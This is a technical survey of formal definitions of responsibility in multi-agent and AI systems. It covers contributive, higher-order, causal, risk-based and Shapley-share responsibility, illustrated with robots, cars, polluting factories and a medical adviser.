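In the planning model, a state lists the propositions that are true at a given moment. All the agents act simultaneously in each step, and their joint action determines the next state. The modeller writes one condition for when each agent's action makes a proposition true and another for when the action makes it false. These conditions can refer to what other agents do in the same step. If one action would make a proposition true and another would make it false, the proposition keeps its old value.

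Each agent follows a fixed plan, so the starting state and the agents' plans together determine the whole record. Outcomes are LTLf formulas about that record. Active and passive responsibility are defined as in the single-agent setting, except that the other agents' plans replace the environment's strategy.

### Three men and a car

Suppose three men push a car off a cliff, and it takes two to move it. No man is actively responsible, because the car would have stayed put if the other two had stood back. No man is passively responsible either, because the other two would have pushed it over without him. This is a case of overdetermination, where the actions were more than enough to produce the result.

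Parker and colleagues therefore adapt a third definition from the philosophers Braham and van Hees. An agent is contributively responsible for an outcome that occurred if it belongs to some group J such that:

1. The plans of J's members guarantee the outcome, whatever the other agents do.
2. Without this agent's plan, the plans of the remaining members do not guarantee it.

For the first man, J can consist of him and the second man. Together they can move the car, but the second man can't move it alone. The same reasoning applies to the other two, so all three are contributively responsible. J can't be all three men, because the other two could still move the car if one left, but the definition requires only one suitable group.

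Not every agent that takes part is contributively responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses an example in which 15 kg of pollutant kills the fish in a river. Suppose factory A dumps 20 kg and factory B dumps 10 kg. Only A is contributively responsible, because its load is lethal without B's, and B's is not lethal alone.

Parker and colleagues prove that whenever an avoidable outcome occurs, at least one agent is contributively responsible for it. They call this property completeness. The proof removes agents from the group one at a time:

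1. The plans of all the agents together determine the record, so the full group guarantees the outcome.
2. The empty group does not guarantee it, because some joint plan avoids it.
3. As the agents leave one by one, there must be a point where the group stops guaranteeing the outcome. The agent who leaves at that point meets both conditions.

If the three men leave one at a time, the car can still be moved after the first leaves, but not after the second, because the third can't move it alone. The second man to leave therefore makes the difference, and who that is depends on the order. Averaging over all the orders gives the Shapley values, which divide responsibility into shares.

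The theorem guarantees that at least one agent is responsible, but that agent may not be one that can be held accountable. Suppose the modeller treats the weather as an agent with a fixed plan to rain on the plant in the morning and the evening. The plant then gets at least two waterings whatever the robot does, so if the robot does nothing, only the weather is contributively responsible for missing the goal of exactly one watering. The definition also ignores which action took effect first, so a factory that dumps a lethal load into a river still counts as a contributor even if the fish were already dead.

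### Two cars at a junction

In the junction example, two cars each choose to move or wait at two successive steps. A car that moves while the other waits gets across. If both move at once before either has crossed, they collide and neither can move again. Moving after crossing has no effect, so each car effectively has three plans.

| Car 1's plan | Car 2 moves at once | Car 2 waits, then moves | Car 2 never moves |
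|---|---|---|---|
| Move at once | Collision | Both cross | Only car 1 crosses |
| Wait, then move | Both cross | Collision | Only car 1 crosses |
| Never move | Only car 2 crosses | Only car 2 crosses | Neither crosses |

If both cars move at once, each is passively responsible for the collision, because waiting one step would have let both cross. Each is also contributively responsible, since neither car's plan alone guaranteed a collision.

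At the start, car 1 doesn't know whether car 2 has already crossed. Moving is safe if it has, but car 2 might still be waiting to cross, so car 1 anticipates passive responsibility for a collision under both plans that involve moving.

Before pushing, each of the three men can foresee a case in which exactly one of the others pushes too, so that his own push sends the car over. Each therefore anticipates passive responsibility, even though nobody bears it after all three have pushed. Parker and colleagues prove that an agent anticipates contributive responsibility for an outcome under exactly the same plans as it anticipates passive responsibility.

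### Coordinating without communication

Suppose several agents share a goal but cannot communicate, and each picks a plan under which it anticipates no passive responsibility for failure. Parker and colleagues prove that the agents will then achieve the goal if any joint plan could achieve it. They derive this from the completeness theorem, but there is also a more direct argument:

1. Start with a joint plan that achieves the goal.
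2. Replace the first agent's part with the plan that agent actually picked. The joint plan must still succeed. Otherwise the agent would be passively responsible for the failure, and it would have anticipated this.
3. Do the same for each of the other agents in turn. By the end, everyone is following the plan they picked, and the joint plan still succeeds.

For example, suppose two agents each stand next to a different table, and the goal is to lift both tables. Neither agent can guarantee this alone. An agent has done all it can once it lifts its own table, but it could be responsible for the failure if it does nothing while the other lifts, so both agents lift their tables.

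The theorem doesn't guarantee that such plans exist. As with strategies, an agent anticipates no passive responsibility for failure only if its plan is dominant. Suppose the goal at the junction is for both cars to cross. If car 2 moves at once, car 1 has to wait, and if car 2 waits and then moves, car 1 has to move at once. No single plan does both, so car 1 anticipates passive responsibility whichever plan it chooses, and the theorem doesn't help.

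If the only goal is to avoid a collision, never moving is a dominant strategy. If both cars follow it, they don't collide, but neither gets across.

Parker and colleagues suggest that anticipating responsibility can help agents coordinate towards a common goal. This seems plausible for work that can be divided like the tables, but less so when the agents have to do different things and nothing determines which agent does what. A give-way rule solves the junction problem by letting both cars assume that car 1 goes first. Moving at once is then dominant for car 1, and waiting one step before moving is dominant for car 2.

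### Responsibility gaps and diffusion

A responsibility gap is an avoidable bad outcome for which no individual is responsible under the chosen definition. The example of the three men has a gap under active and passive responsibility, but not under contributive responsibility.

In their work on sequential decisions, Jiang and Naumov look for gaps under the stricter "would" reading, where an agent is responsible only if it could have guaranteed that the outcome would not occur. They also study diffusion, in which more than one agent is responsible, and argue that it leads to a "circle of blame" and to bystanders who leave it to others to act.

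The order in which agents choose can affect both problems. In one example, a salsa team has one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. Each picks a red, white or blue costume, and the team is disqualified unless Ann's costume matches at least one of the men's. All three pick different colours, so the team is disqualified. Each agent knows the earlier choices, so who is responsible depends on the order.

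| Order of choosing | Responsible for the disqualification |
|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann and Charles |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann |

Having the agents decide in a fixed order doesn't always close a responsibility gap. In Shi's clemency example, a prisoner on death row avoids execution only if both the board and the governor support clemency. If the board decides first and refuses, nobody is responsible for the execution under the "would" reading. The board could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might still have refused, and the governor cannot overrule the board. The same problem arises if the governor decides first.

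Taking turns also can't remove diffusion of responsibility that exists when everyone chooses at once. Suppose two factories each dump 10 kg of pollutant into a river, and the fish die only because both did. Either factory could have saved the fish by holding back, and this remains true if one decides after the other.

Giving all the power to one agent avoids both gaps and diffusion, but Jiang and Naumov show that less drastic arrangements can also avoid both. Checking whether a given arrangement does so is hard. To rule out gaps, a program must check that for every combination of choices that ends badly, some agent had an alternative that would have prevented the bad outcome whatever choices came later. Checking for gaps and diffusion together is easier, in the worst case, than checking for gaps alone.

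### Responsibility for the lack of a responsible agent

Shi introduced higher-order responsibility, which offers another way to deal with the remaining gaps. Suppose factories A and B each have 20 kg of pollutant, and A decides first and dumps its load. A could not have guaranteed that the fish would live, because B might have dumped too, and B cannot save them once A has dumped. So nobody is responsible under the "would" reading.

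But if A had held back, B could have guaranteed that the fish lived, so B would have been responsible if they died. A could therefore have prevented the gap. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility, or responsibility "for the fact that no one is accountable". They compare it to a conference where nobody reviews a paper. The reviewer is responsible if the chair assigned one, and otherwise the chair is second-order responsible.

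A second-order gap is an outcome for which nobody is responsible even in this sense. If such a gap occurs, an agent that could have prevented it is third-order responsible. Suppose three factories each have 20 kg and decide in turn whether to dump it, in the order A, B, C. If only C dumps, C is responsible in the ordinary sense. If A does not dump but B does, B is second-order responsible. If A dumps, A is third-order responsible.

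Jiang and Naumov prove that when n agents each act once, in turn, every avoidable harm has a responsible agent of order n or lower. The proof starts from any combination of choices that avoids the harm and works backwards:

1. If everyone before the last agent follows this combination, the last agent can complete it. If harm still occurs, the last agent is first-order responsible.
2. If everyone before the second-to-last agent follows the combination, that agent can follow it too. This would leave either no harm or a last agent who is first-order responsible. So if harm occurs and nobody is first-order responsible, the second-to-last agent is second-order responsible.
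3. Each earlier agent adds at most one order, so order n is enough by the time the argument reaches the first agent.

Shi had proved a weaker limit for games in which agents may act repeatedly. With the three factories, Shi's limit guarantees that no gap remains at order seven, while Jiang and Naumov's guarantees this at order three. Sometimes a lower order is enough. If A has 20 kg but B and C have only 10 kg each, second-order responsibility closes every gap.

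The main alternative is to hold groups responsible. Suppose A holds back, and B and C both dump 20 kg. Under the usual approach, responsibility falls on the smallest group that could have saved the fish, which is B and C together. Contributive responsibility also applies to both. Under the higher-order approach, only B is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov count as an advantage because it avoids diffusion of responsibility.

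A drawback of this approach is that C bears no responsibility of any order, even though it dumped a lethal load. The order of responsibility also doesn't measure how serious an agent's part was. When A dumps first and kills the fish by itself, it is only third-order responsible, although most people would surely blame A before anyone else. The approach seems better suited to people like the conference chair, whose job is to make sure someone is accountable.

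### Several values at once

Agents may also have to balance several values. In their later work, Parker and colleagues give the shopping-centre robot several jobs, including watering plants, emptying bins and cleaning windows, and a customer can help or hinder it.

Suppose the robot had time to water the plants or empty the bins, but not both, and it did neither. It is responsible for the dry plants and for the full bins, each considered separately. Holding it responsible for both together would treat it as if it had time for both. Parker and colleagues therefore require an accusation to be consistent, meaning that a single alternative strategy would have avoided all the failures it includes.

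"Attributing Responsibility to AI Agents with Temporal Logic and Automata" also requires an accusation to include any good outcome that the alternative would have given up. Suppose the robot cleaned the windows but neglected the plants and bins, and the alternative was to take care of the plants and bins but leave the windows dirty. The robot is then responsible for the dry plants, the full bins and the clean windows together, because leaving out the windows would make its choice look worse than it was.

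An agent has an excuse if its strategy could have done better than the accuser's alternative. Parker and colleagues considered a stricter rule, which excuses the agent only if its possible advantage is at least as large as the shortfall it is accused of. They rejected this rule because of cases like the following, where the numbers are how many tasks the robot completes.

| Robot's strategy | Customer's first behaviour | Customer's second behaviour | Customer's third behaviour |
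|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Strategy A can beat B by three tasks, but B never beats A by more than two. Under the stricter rule, the robot would therefore have no excuse for choosing B over A when the customer behaves in the way that lets A win by three. Similarly, it could lack an excuse for choosing C over B, or A over C. Since every choice could be inexcusable, the robot cannot use the rule to rank its strategies consistently.

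Under the weaker rule, the strategies that minimise inexcusable responsibility are exactly the best-effort ones, as with a single outcome. If excuses don't count, the best strategies are those that minimise worst-case regret, the largest shortfall from what the agent could have achieved against the same behaviour by others. With a fixed time limit, at least one strategy always meets both standards.

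This helps with the plant example, where several strategies were best-effort for exactly one watering. Suppose the robot also has a more important value, that the plant gets some water. If the robot never waters and no rain falls, it fails on both values when it could have satisfied them. If it waters in the evening only after a dry morning, the plant always gets some water, so the robot's worst-case regret is smaller. Parker and colleagues caution that minimising worst-case regret isn't always best, because another strategy might do much better overall.

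### From one strategic agent to many

*Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* uses strategies instead of fixed plans, but models only one agent. Treating all the other agents as the environment can give wrong verdicts about responsibility, because the environment always sees the agent's move before responding, while two cars that move simultaneously can't see each other's moves first. A model with several agents must specify what each one knows when it chooses.

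The definition of contributive responsibility also applies to strategies, and so does the completeness proof if the environment counts as an agent. If the environment doesn't count as an agent, the proof fails at the first step, because the outcome may still depend on the weather even when the strategies of all the robots are fixed. There could then be an avoidable failure for which no robot is responsible.

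The coordination argument holds for any environment strategy, including unfavorable weather. Suppose each robot has a dominant strategy for a shared goal. If some joint strategy achieves the goal against a given environment strategy, the robots' strategies can be replaced with their dominant ones, one at a time, and the goal is still achieved. Best-effort strategies do not have this property. At the junction, moving immediately and waiting one step are both best-effort strategies for getting both cars across, but the cars collide if they make the same choice. Avoiding strong passive responsibility is therefore not enough for coordination.

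Agents also need assumptions about one another, such as the give-way rule. *Specifying Agent Strategy Spaces via LTL Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent an LTL goal over infinite runs and a set of assumptions about the others' strategies. These assumptions can be wrong, and they can be nested, so one agent can rely on what another assumes about a third. Within each step, some agents can move simultaneously and others in turn.

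To find out which agents broke their specifications, Aminof and colleagues build a "guardrail" automaton for each agent. It accepts a record as soon as none of the agent's permitted strategies could have produced it, which shows the step at which the agent broke its specification. For example, car 2's specification might forbid it to move until car 1 has moved in an earlier step. If both cars move in the first step, car 2's guardrail automaton accepts the record after that step. The method needs only the record and the specification, so it also works for agents whose strategies nobody can inspect.

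An agent can break its specification without doing any damage, so a violation alone does not make it responsible for harm. But Aminof and colleagues can also check whether the agents' specifications together guarantee a shared goal. If they do, any failure to reach the goal means that at least one agent broke its specification and is at fault. It may still be impossible to tell which one, because no finite record can show that an agent will never do something it was supposed to do eventually.

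## Having been able to prevent an outcome versus having caused it

An agent can be passively responsible for a harm it did nothing to cause. If a guard watches someone poison a drink and could have stopped it, both the guard and the poisoner are passively responsible. In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026) object that such definitions compare the choices agents had and ignore whose acts caused the outcome.

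They also think it is confusing to call these comparisons "causal", as De Giacomo and colleagues do, and call them "strategic" instead. Karimian and colleagues consider an agent causally responsible only if one of its moves was an actual cause, meaning an event in the record that contributed to the outcome.

### Why the but-for test fails

The simplest test for an actual cause is the but-for test, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Passive responsibility applies the same test to strategies instead of events.

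In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so the but-for test does not count her throw as a cause. Philosophers call this preemption because Suzy's rock broke the bottle before Billy's could. If both rocks hit at once and either would have been enough to break the bottle, the outcome is overdetermined, and the but-for test counts neither throw as a cause.

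The plant example also includes a case of preemption. The robot waters the plant in the morning, but rain that evening would have watered it anyway.

### Tracing an outcome back through the record

Karimian and colleagues work in the situation calculus, a logic that describes the world by the sequence of actions performed so far. The agents' simultaneous moves in each step form a joint move. The analysis works backwards from the outcome:

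1. **Direct cause.** Find the joint move that made the outcome true, where the outcome then stayed true until the end of the record.
2. **Causal chain.** Treat "this joint move is possible, and the outcome would hold after it" as a new effect. Find the earlier joint move that made this true, and repeat until there is nothing left to explain.
3. **Minimal moves.** At each link, replace individual moves with "wait", which is always allowed and changes nothing. Keep only the smallest sets of moves that would still have produced the effect, given the rest of the record.

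The chain is needed because an early act may contribute to an outcome only through a later one. If one prison guard loads a gun and another shoots an inmate with it, the loading is also a cause of the death.

In their version of the bottle example, Suzy has small stones and needs two throws to break the bottle, while Billy has a large stone and needs one.

| Step | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks up two stones | Does something else |
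| 2 | Throws | Picks up a stone |
| 3 | Does something else | Does something else |
| 4 | Throws | Throws |

The bottle breaks in step 4, so the joint move in that step is the direct cause. Step 1 is part of the causal chain because Suzy could not have thrown without stones, and step 2 is part of it because it prepared both final throws, but step 3 contributed nothing.

Reducing the joint moves to minimal sets gives two chains, one containing Suzy's three moves and the other Billy's two. Neither chain contains both final throws, because either throw alone was enough. Suzy and Billy are therefore both causally responsible.

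Now suppose both pick up their stones in step 1, Suzy throws in steps 2 and 3, and Billy throws in step 4. The bottle breaks in step 3. Billy's throw comes too late to belong to any chain, so only Suzy caused the breakage.

### Two killers, a waiter and a guard

Karimian and colleagues compare the two kinds of responsibility using the example of an attempted murder. Two killers each put half a lethal dose of poison into a drink in the first step, and a waiter serves it in the second. If she had not served it, the second killer would have done so in the third step. A guard could have intervened before or during the serving but never did.

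An agent or group has combined responsibility if it is both causally and passively responsible. For a group, all members must also have contributed to the same causal chain.

| Who | Causally responsible? | Passively responsible? | Combined responsibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two killers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The waiter | Yes | No | No |
| The guard | No | Yes | No |

Serving the drink was the direct cause of the attempt, and the causal chain goes back to both doses of poison. The killers could have prevented the attempt by not poisoning the drink. The waiter could not have prevented it by refusing to serve the drink, because the second killer had a backup plan. The guard could have prevented it, but none of the guard's actions were part of the causal chain.

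These verdicts fit most people's intuitions, but the waiter's depends on the second killer happening to have a backup plan. Without that plan, she could have prevented the attempt by not serving, and would then have combined responsibility even if she knew nothing about the poison. Karimian and colleagues describe her as an innocent bystander, but they acknowledge that their definition has no condition about knowledge or intention.

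The definition also lets groups include members they don't need, because adding anyone to a passively responsible group gives another passively responsible group. The first killer and the waiter therefore have combined responsibility, since both contributed to the chain and the killer could have withheld his dose. Karimian and colleagues recommend looking at minimal groups, which excludes the waiter and makes each killer responsible on his own, because half a dose was not enough to kill.

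### Degrees of responsibility

An older approach describes a situation with variables and equations. Each equation determines one variable from the others, so an analyst can change one value and recalculate the rest. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from a definition by Halpern and Judea Pearl, under which an event is a cause of an outcome if:

1. Both the event and the outcome occurred.
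2. There is a contingency, meaning a setting of some other variables, under which changing the event would have prevented the outcome. If the event stays as it was, the outcome must still occur under this contingency, even when the analyst restores any of the remaining variables to their actual values.
3. The event includes nothing superfluous, such as Suzy sneezing as she throws.

Suzy's throw passes because it would have decided the outcome if Billy had not thrown. Billy's throw would likewise have decided the outcome if Suzy had not thrown. But Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle stays whole even when he throws and Suzy does not. His throw therefore fails the second condition.

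This result requires separate variables for throwing and hitting. In a simpler model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle, both throws count as causes. Karimian and colleagues don't need the extra variables because the order of events in the record already shows which throw broke the bottle.

Chockler and Halpern then define a degree of responsibility:

degree = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of variables whose actual values must change to create a suitable contingency. An event that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the winner's voters has degree 1.

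If the robot waters the plant in both steps and it rains in both, each of the four waterings has a degree of responsibility of 1/4 for the plant getting water at least once. The outcome would depend on any one of them only if the other three were removed. Chockler and Halpern suggest using degrees of responsibility to measure fault tolerance, since a system is fragile if an outcome depends on a single component.

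Some evidence suggests that the measure matches how people assign responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveys experiments in which participants judged the responsibility of members of a group. The measure predicted their judgments better than a simple counterfactual model.

In the attempted murder, however, both killers and the guard have degree 1, because each could have prevented the attempt by changing one action. The waiter also has degree 1 if the analyst may hold fixed that the second killer did not serve the drink. If the analyst rules this out as unrealistic because the second killer had a backup plan, the contingency has to remove that plan, and the waiter's degree falls to 1/2.

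Karimian and colleagues know of no work besides Chockler and Halpern's that links responsibility to actual causation. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) is another example. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025) also connects structural equations to the kind of game models used to reason about strategies.

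### Causes as temporal properties

For a system that runs indefinitely, listing individual events can produce an infinite list of causes. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems*, therefore describe a cause as a temporal property of the system's inputs, such as "a request eventually arrives". The effect is a temporal property of its outputs. On a given trace, a property C is a cause of an effect E if:

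1. The trace satisfies both C and E.
2. For every input sequence that violates C and otherwise stays as close as possible to the actual one, E can fail. The analysis may reset some outputs to their recorded values to show this.
3. No stricter property than C meets the first two conditions.

One example from the literature is an arbiter, a component that grants users access to a shared resource. Suppose an arbiter grants access to two users in turn, whether or not they ask. A user's request is then not a cause of the grant that follows, because the grant would have come anyway.

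The resets deal with preemption. Suppose a properly working arbiter receives two requests in a row, and the first leads to a grant. Without the first request, the second would have led to a grant one step later. The recorded trace has no grant at that later step, so resetting the output to its recorded value removes the later grant. The first request therefore counts as the cause of the original grant.

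Coenen and colleagues check a proposed cause by building a counterfactual automaton. It contains a copy of the system for each step of the recorded trace, plus extra inputs that trigger the resets. The check has to compare several traces, much as CheckDom compares two days. Coenen and colleagues prove that no property of individual traces could replace this comparison.

Later work automated the search for causes. Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2023), in *Checking and Sketching Causes on Temporal Sequences*, built the first tool for checking a proposed temporal cause. The tool can also search for a cause by trying candidates one after another. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Temporal Causality*, construct the cause directly as an automaton. Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) show in *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality* that this automaton can be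 doubly exponential in the size of the effect, and that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case.

The 2024 definition uses the traces most similar to the recorded one on which the effect persists. Suppose the robot waters only in the morning, rain falls only in the evening, and the effect is at least one watering. The effect disappears only if both waterings are removed, so the cause is "the robot waters in the morning or it rains in the evening". This correctly describes what the outcome depended on, but it doesn't single out the robot.

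Fionda, Ielo and Ricca (2026), in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, apply this kind of analysis to LTLf. Their contrastive explanations are minimal sets of recorded facts whose change would reverse the outcome. They prove that when the trace's length is fixed, these sets are the same as the causes given by an existing definition for LTLf. They also look for minimal sets of facts that guarantee the outcome whatever else changes.

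On a dry day when the robot never waters, the robot's inaction in the morning and the lack of rain in the evening are each a contrastive explanation for the dry plant. Only all four facts together guarantee a dry plant: no watering in the morning or evening, and no rain in the morning or evening.

Such explanations help engineers repair a system, but they don't always show who caused the outcome. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026) point out in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems* that Suzy's throw and Billy's throw are each a minimal sufficient reason for the broken bottle, even when Suzy's rock hits it first. They recommend actual causation for accountability.

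### Gaps in the combined notion

Combined responsibility brings back a problem that actual causation was supposed to solve. Suppose Suzy and Billy follow fixed plans, and Suzy breaks the bottle one step before Billy throws. Only Suzy caused the breakage, but she is not passively responsible, because Billy would have broken the bottle anyway. Together they could have prevented the breakage, but Billy did not help cause it. So nobody has combined responsibility for the broken bottle, alone or as a group.

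The same gap appears if both final throws land at the same time. Suzy and Billy then belong to different chains, so they don't qualify as a group, and neither alone could have saved the bottle. An investigator who reports only combined responsibility would miss both cases. Reporting the causal and strategic verdicts separately seems better.

There is also a case for leaving actual causation out of a definition of responsibility. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) considers two players who act in the same way on the same information, although only one is an actual cause. The survey suggests there is reason to prefer a definition that treats them alike. If Suzy and Billy throw equally carelessly, only luck makes Suzy's throw the cause. That may matter for deciding who pays for the bottle, but it is a poor reason to correct only Suzy's behaviour.

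Omissions are a larger gap for artificial agents. Karimian and colleagues hold that doing nothing is never an actual cause. Suppose the robot never waters the plant, no rain falls, and the plant dies. Replacing the robot's inaction with "wait" changes nothing, so the robot belongs to no causal chain and cannot have combined responsibility, even though this case motivated passive responsibility. The result would differ if the robot had switched off an automatic sprinkler, because waiting would have let the sprinkler run.

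Karimian and colleagues' account also covers only outcomes that start out false and become true, so it can explain how a plant died but not what kept it alive. They leave this second kind of causation to future work.

Actual causation can include omissions. Chockler and Halpern's models treat "the robot did not water" like any other value of a variable, and Coenen and colleagues use the absence of an input as a cause in one of their proofs. But counting every omission makes everyone who could have helped a cause, including passers-by with no connection to the plant. Karimian and colleagues suggest that obligations could distinguish between people who could have helped. For example, a daycare worker should bear more responsibility than other bystanders for a child who gets muddy. To apply this to the robot, the model would need to include its duty to water the plant.

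## Probability, risk and degrees of responsibility

The definitions so far consider what can happen but not how likely it is.

Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, use a medical example to show what this leaves out. An artificial health adviser has to choose a treatment for a patient who has a 60% chance of dying if untreated. The chance of death is 55% under treatment A, 30% under B and 10% under C.

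Neither the "would" nor the "could" reading of passive responsibility distinguishes the best treatment from the worst. On the "would" reading, the adviser is never responsible for a death, because no treatment guarantees survival. On the "could" reading, it is responsible for every death, even after choosing C, because the patient might have survived on another treatment.

Strong passive responsibility, which requires an alternative that dominates the agent's choice, doesn't distinguish the three treatments either. An environment strategy here fixes whether the patient would live or die under each treatment, so there are eight strategies. In one the patient would survive only on A, in another only on B, and in another only on C. No treatment therefore dominates any other, so all three are best-effort, and the agent bears no strong passive responsibility whichever it chooses.

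Treatment A gets no blame because of patients who would survive on A but die on C. There are at most 10 of them in every 100, since only 10 die on C, and there may be none. But an LTLf specification cannot express that C saves everyone whom A saves, because a formula describes one record at a time.

The plant example has the same problem. Suppose rain has a 10% chance in each step, whatever the robot does, and the goal is exactly one watering. A robot that never waters fails 82% of the time but is not to blame under the strong form. A robot that always waters in the evening and never in the morning fails only 19% of the time but is to blame, because watering in the evening only after a dry morning, which fails 10% of the time, is at least as good in all weather.

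### Blame for the risk itself

Gladyshev and colleagues drop the requirement that the harm must occur. They define two kinds of responsibility for risk:

- **Not taking the safest option.** The agent's action gave the harm a probability of at least r, for some number r, and the agent knew of an action that would have kept it below r.
- **Increasing the risk.** The harm had probability r beforehand, the agent's action raised it above r, and the agent knew of an action that would not have done so.

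For a group, every member must know which joint action would have been safer, and no smaller group could have achieved the same. In the table's second example, a self-driving car on a motorway can speed up, keep its speed or stop in a car park.

| Choice | Risk beforehand | Risk after the choice | Blamed for not taking the safest option? | Blamed for increasing the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 60% | 55% | Yes | No |
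| Treatment B | 60% | 30% | Yes | No |
| Treatment C | 60% | 10% | No | No |
| Speed up | 0.001% | 0.005% | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the same speed | 0.001% | 0.001% | Yes | No |
| Stop | 0.001% | 0% | No | No |

These verdicts are the same whether or not the patient dies or the car crashes. The "would" reading, however, treats two cars differently if both speed up in the same way but only one has an accident. Another weakness of the strong form is that it blames keeping the same speed as much as speeding up, because stopping rules out an accident and so dominates both.

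The increased-risk definition seems right for the car, since nobody expects a driver to park whenever that would be slightly safer. It seems wrong for the adviser, who would escape blame for giving treatment A just because doing nothing would have been worse. Gladyshev and colleagues do not choose between the definitions. They regard their main contribution as the logic that can express both, along with variants such as one that tolerates some extra risk. For example, if the adviser may exceed the lowest possible risk by up to 20 percentage points, treatment B is acceptable and A is not.

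*Reasoning about group responsibility for exceeding risk threshold in one-shot games* uses another variant, which sets a fixed limit on risk. An agent is responsible if it exceeds the limit when it could have stayed within it. With a limit of 0.001%, only the car that speeds up is responsible. Gladyshev and colleagues object that laws against endangering people rarely give a number. A stricter limit can also reduce responsibility. If the limit for the patient is 20%, the adviser is responsible for choosing A or B. If it is 5%, no treatment meets it, so the adviser is not responsible even for choosing A.

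### Dividing responsibility for a crash

When several agents create a risk together, an investigator may want to know how much each contributed. Mu and Najib model such cases as concurrent stochastic games, in which all agents choose at the same time and their joint action determines the probability of each possible next state.

In their example, two vehicles approach a junction in snow. When braking, vehicle 1 has a 0.2 chance of failing to stop and vehicle 2 has a 0.6 chance. They avoid a crash if either one stops. Suppose neither brakes, so they are certain to crash.

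Mu and Najib first apply a yes-or-no test from legal theory, the "necessary element of a sufficient set". The test extends contributive responsibility to settings with chance, and both vehicles meet it. But it still requires a group whose strategies make the crash certain. If vehicle 1's strategy were to brake one time in a thousand, no group would guarantee a crash, and neither vehicle would be responsible.

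The degrees of responsibility avoid this problem. Each group of vehicles gets a value, which is the lowest possible probability of a crash if the group keeps to its strategy and everyone else tries to prevent one:

- If both vehicles keep to their strategies, the value is 1.
- If only vehicle 1 does, vehicle 2 brakes and fails to stop with probability 0.6.
- If only vehicle 2 does, vehicle 1 brakes and fails to stop with probability 0.2.
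- If neither does, both brake, and both fail to stop with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

A vehicle's share is its Shapley value, here the average amount it adds to the probability of a crash over the two possible orders.

| Order | Added by vehicle 1 | Added by vehicle 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 first | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 |
| Vehicle 2 first | 1 − 0.2 = 0.80 | 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
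| Average | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk the vehicles could have avoided. The remaining 0.12 is due to the snow. If both vehicles brake and still crash, both shares are 0.

Mu and Najib's measure depends on the agents' strategies and not on what actually happened, although they describe it as retrospective. If vehicle 1 doesn't brake and vehicle 2 does, vehicle 1's share is 0.48 whether or not they crash. The shares therefore measure responsibility for an avoidable risk, much as the definitions of Gladyshev and colleagues do.

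Mu and Najib prove three fairness properties. The shares add up to the avoidable risk, agents that contribute equally get equal shares, and an agent that contributes nothing gets none. They also state that widening an avoidable outcome never lowers an agent's share, but this is false. Suppose two robots both water a plant. Robot 1's share is 1 for the outcome "robot 1 waters the plant" but 1/2 for the wider outcome "the plant gets water", because either robot's watering is enough.

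A similar problem affects their claim that an agent's share for "one outcome or the other" never exceeds the sum of its shares for the two outcomes. Suppose robot 1 opens a valve and robot 2 directs the water to the left plant instead of the right one. Robot 1's share is 1/2 for watering the left plant and 0 for watering the right one. But its share for watering one plant or the other is 1, because opening the valve guarantees that one of them gets watered. The proofs rely on the assumption that higher group values mean higher shares, but a share depends on the differences between group values.

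### Should the vehicle with better brakes bear more?

Vehicle 1 bears more than twice as much responsibility as vehicle 2, although both did the same thing. Mu and Najib attribute the difference to vehicle 1's greater ability to stop. By not braking, it gave up a better chance of preventing the crash than vehicle 2 did.

The effect of the brakes is easier to see in general terms. Let f₁ and f₂ be the probabilities that the vehicles fail to stop when they brake. If neither brakes, the shares are:

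share of vehicle 1 = ½ (1 − f₁)(1 + f₂)

share of vehicle 2 = ½ (1 − f₂)(1 + f₁)

So a vehicle's share falls as its own brakes get worse and rises as the other vehicle's do. If vehicle 2 had no working brakes, its share would be 0 and vehicle 1's would be 0.8. That is reasonable if the question is who could have prevented the crash at the junction, but much less so if someone chose to send a vehicle without brakes out into the snow.

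The model omits that earlier choice. Suppose vehicle 2 could also have stayed off the road, which would have ruled out a crash. If vehicle 1 keeps to its strategy and vehicle 2 tries to prevent a crash, the value falls from 0.6 to 0. The shares become 0.4 for vehicle 1 and 0.6 for vehicle 2, however bad vehicle 2's brakes are. The division is therefore fair only if the model includes the decisions that made one agent less able to prevent the harm. Otherwise an owner could reduce a vehicle's share by neglecting its brakes.

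### Agents that weigh responsibility against reward

Agents can also take their expected share into account when they choose a strategy. Mu and Najib give each agent a utility:

utility = expected reward − λ × share of responsibility

The parameter λ is the weight the agent gives to responsibility. The goal is then to find a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. For outcomes that consist of reaching or avoiding certain states, the paper gives a method for computing an equilibrium using only polynomial memory.

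The worked example uses a weight of 10 and finds an equilibrium in which vehicle 1 brakes with probability 0.42 and vehicle 2 with probability 0.625. However, the group values in this calculation contradict the crash example, because they make the probability of a crash 0 when neither vehicle brakes.

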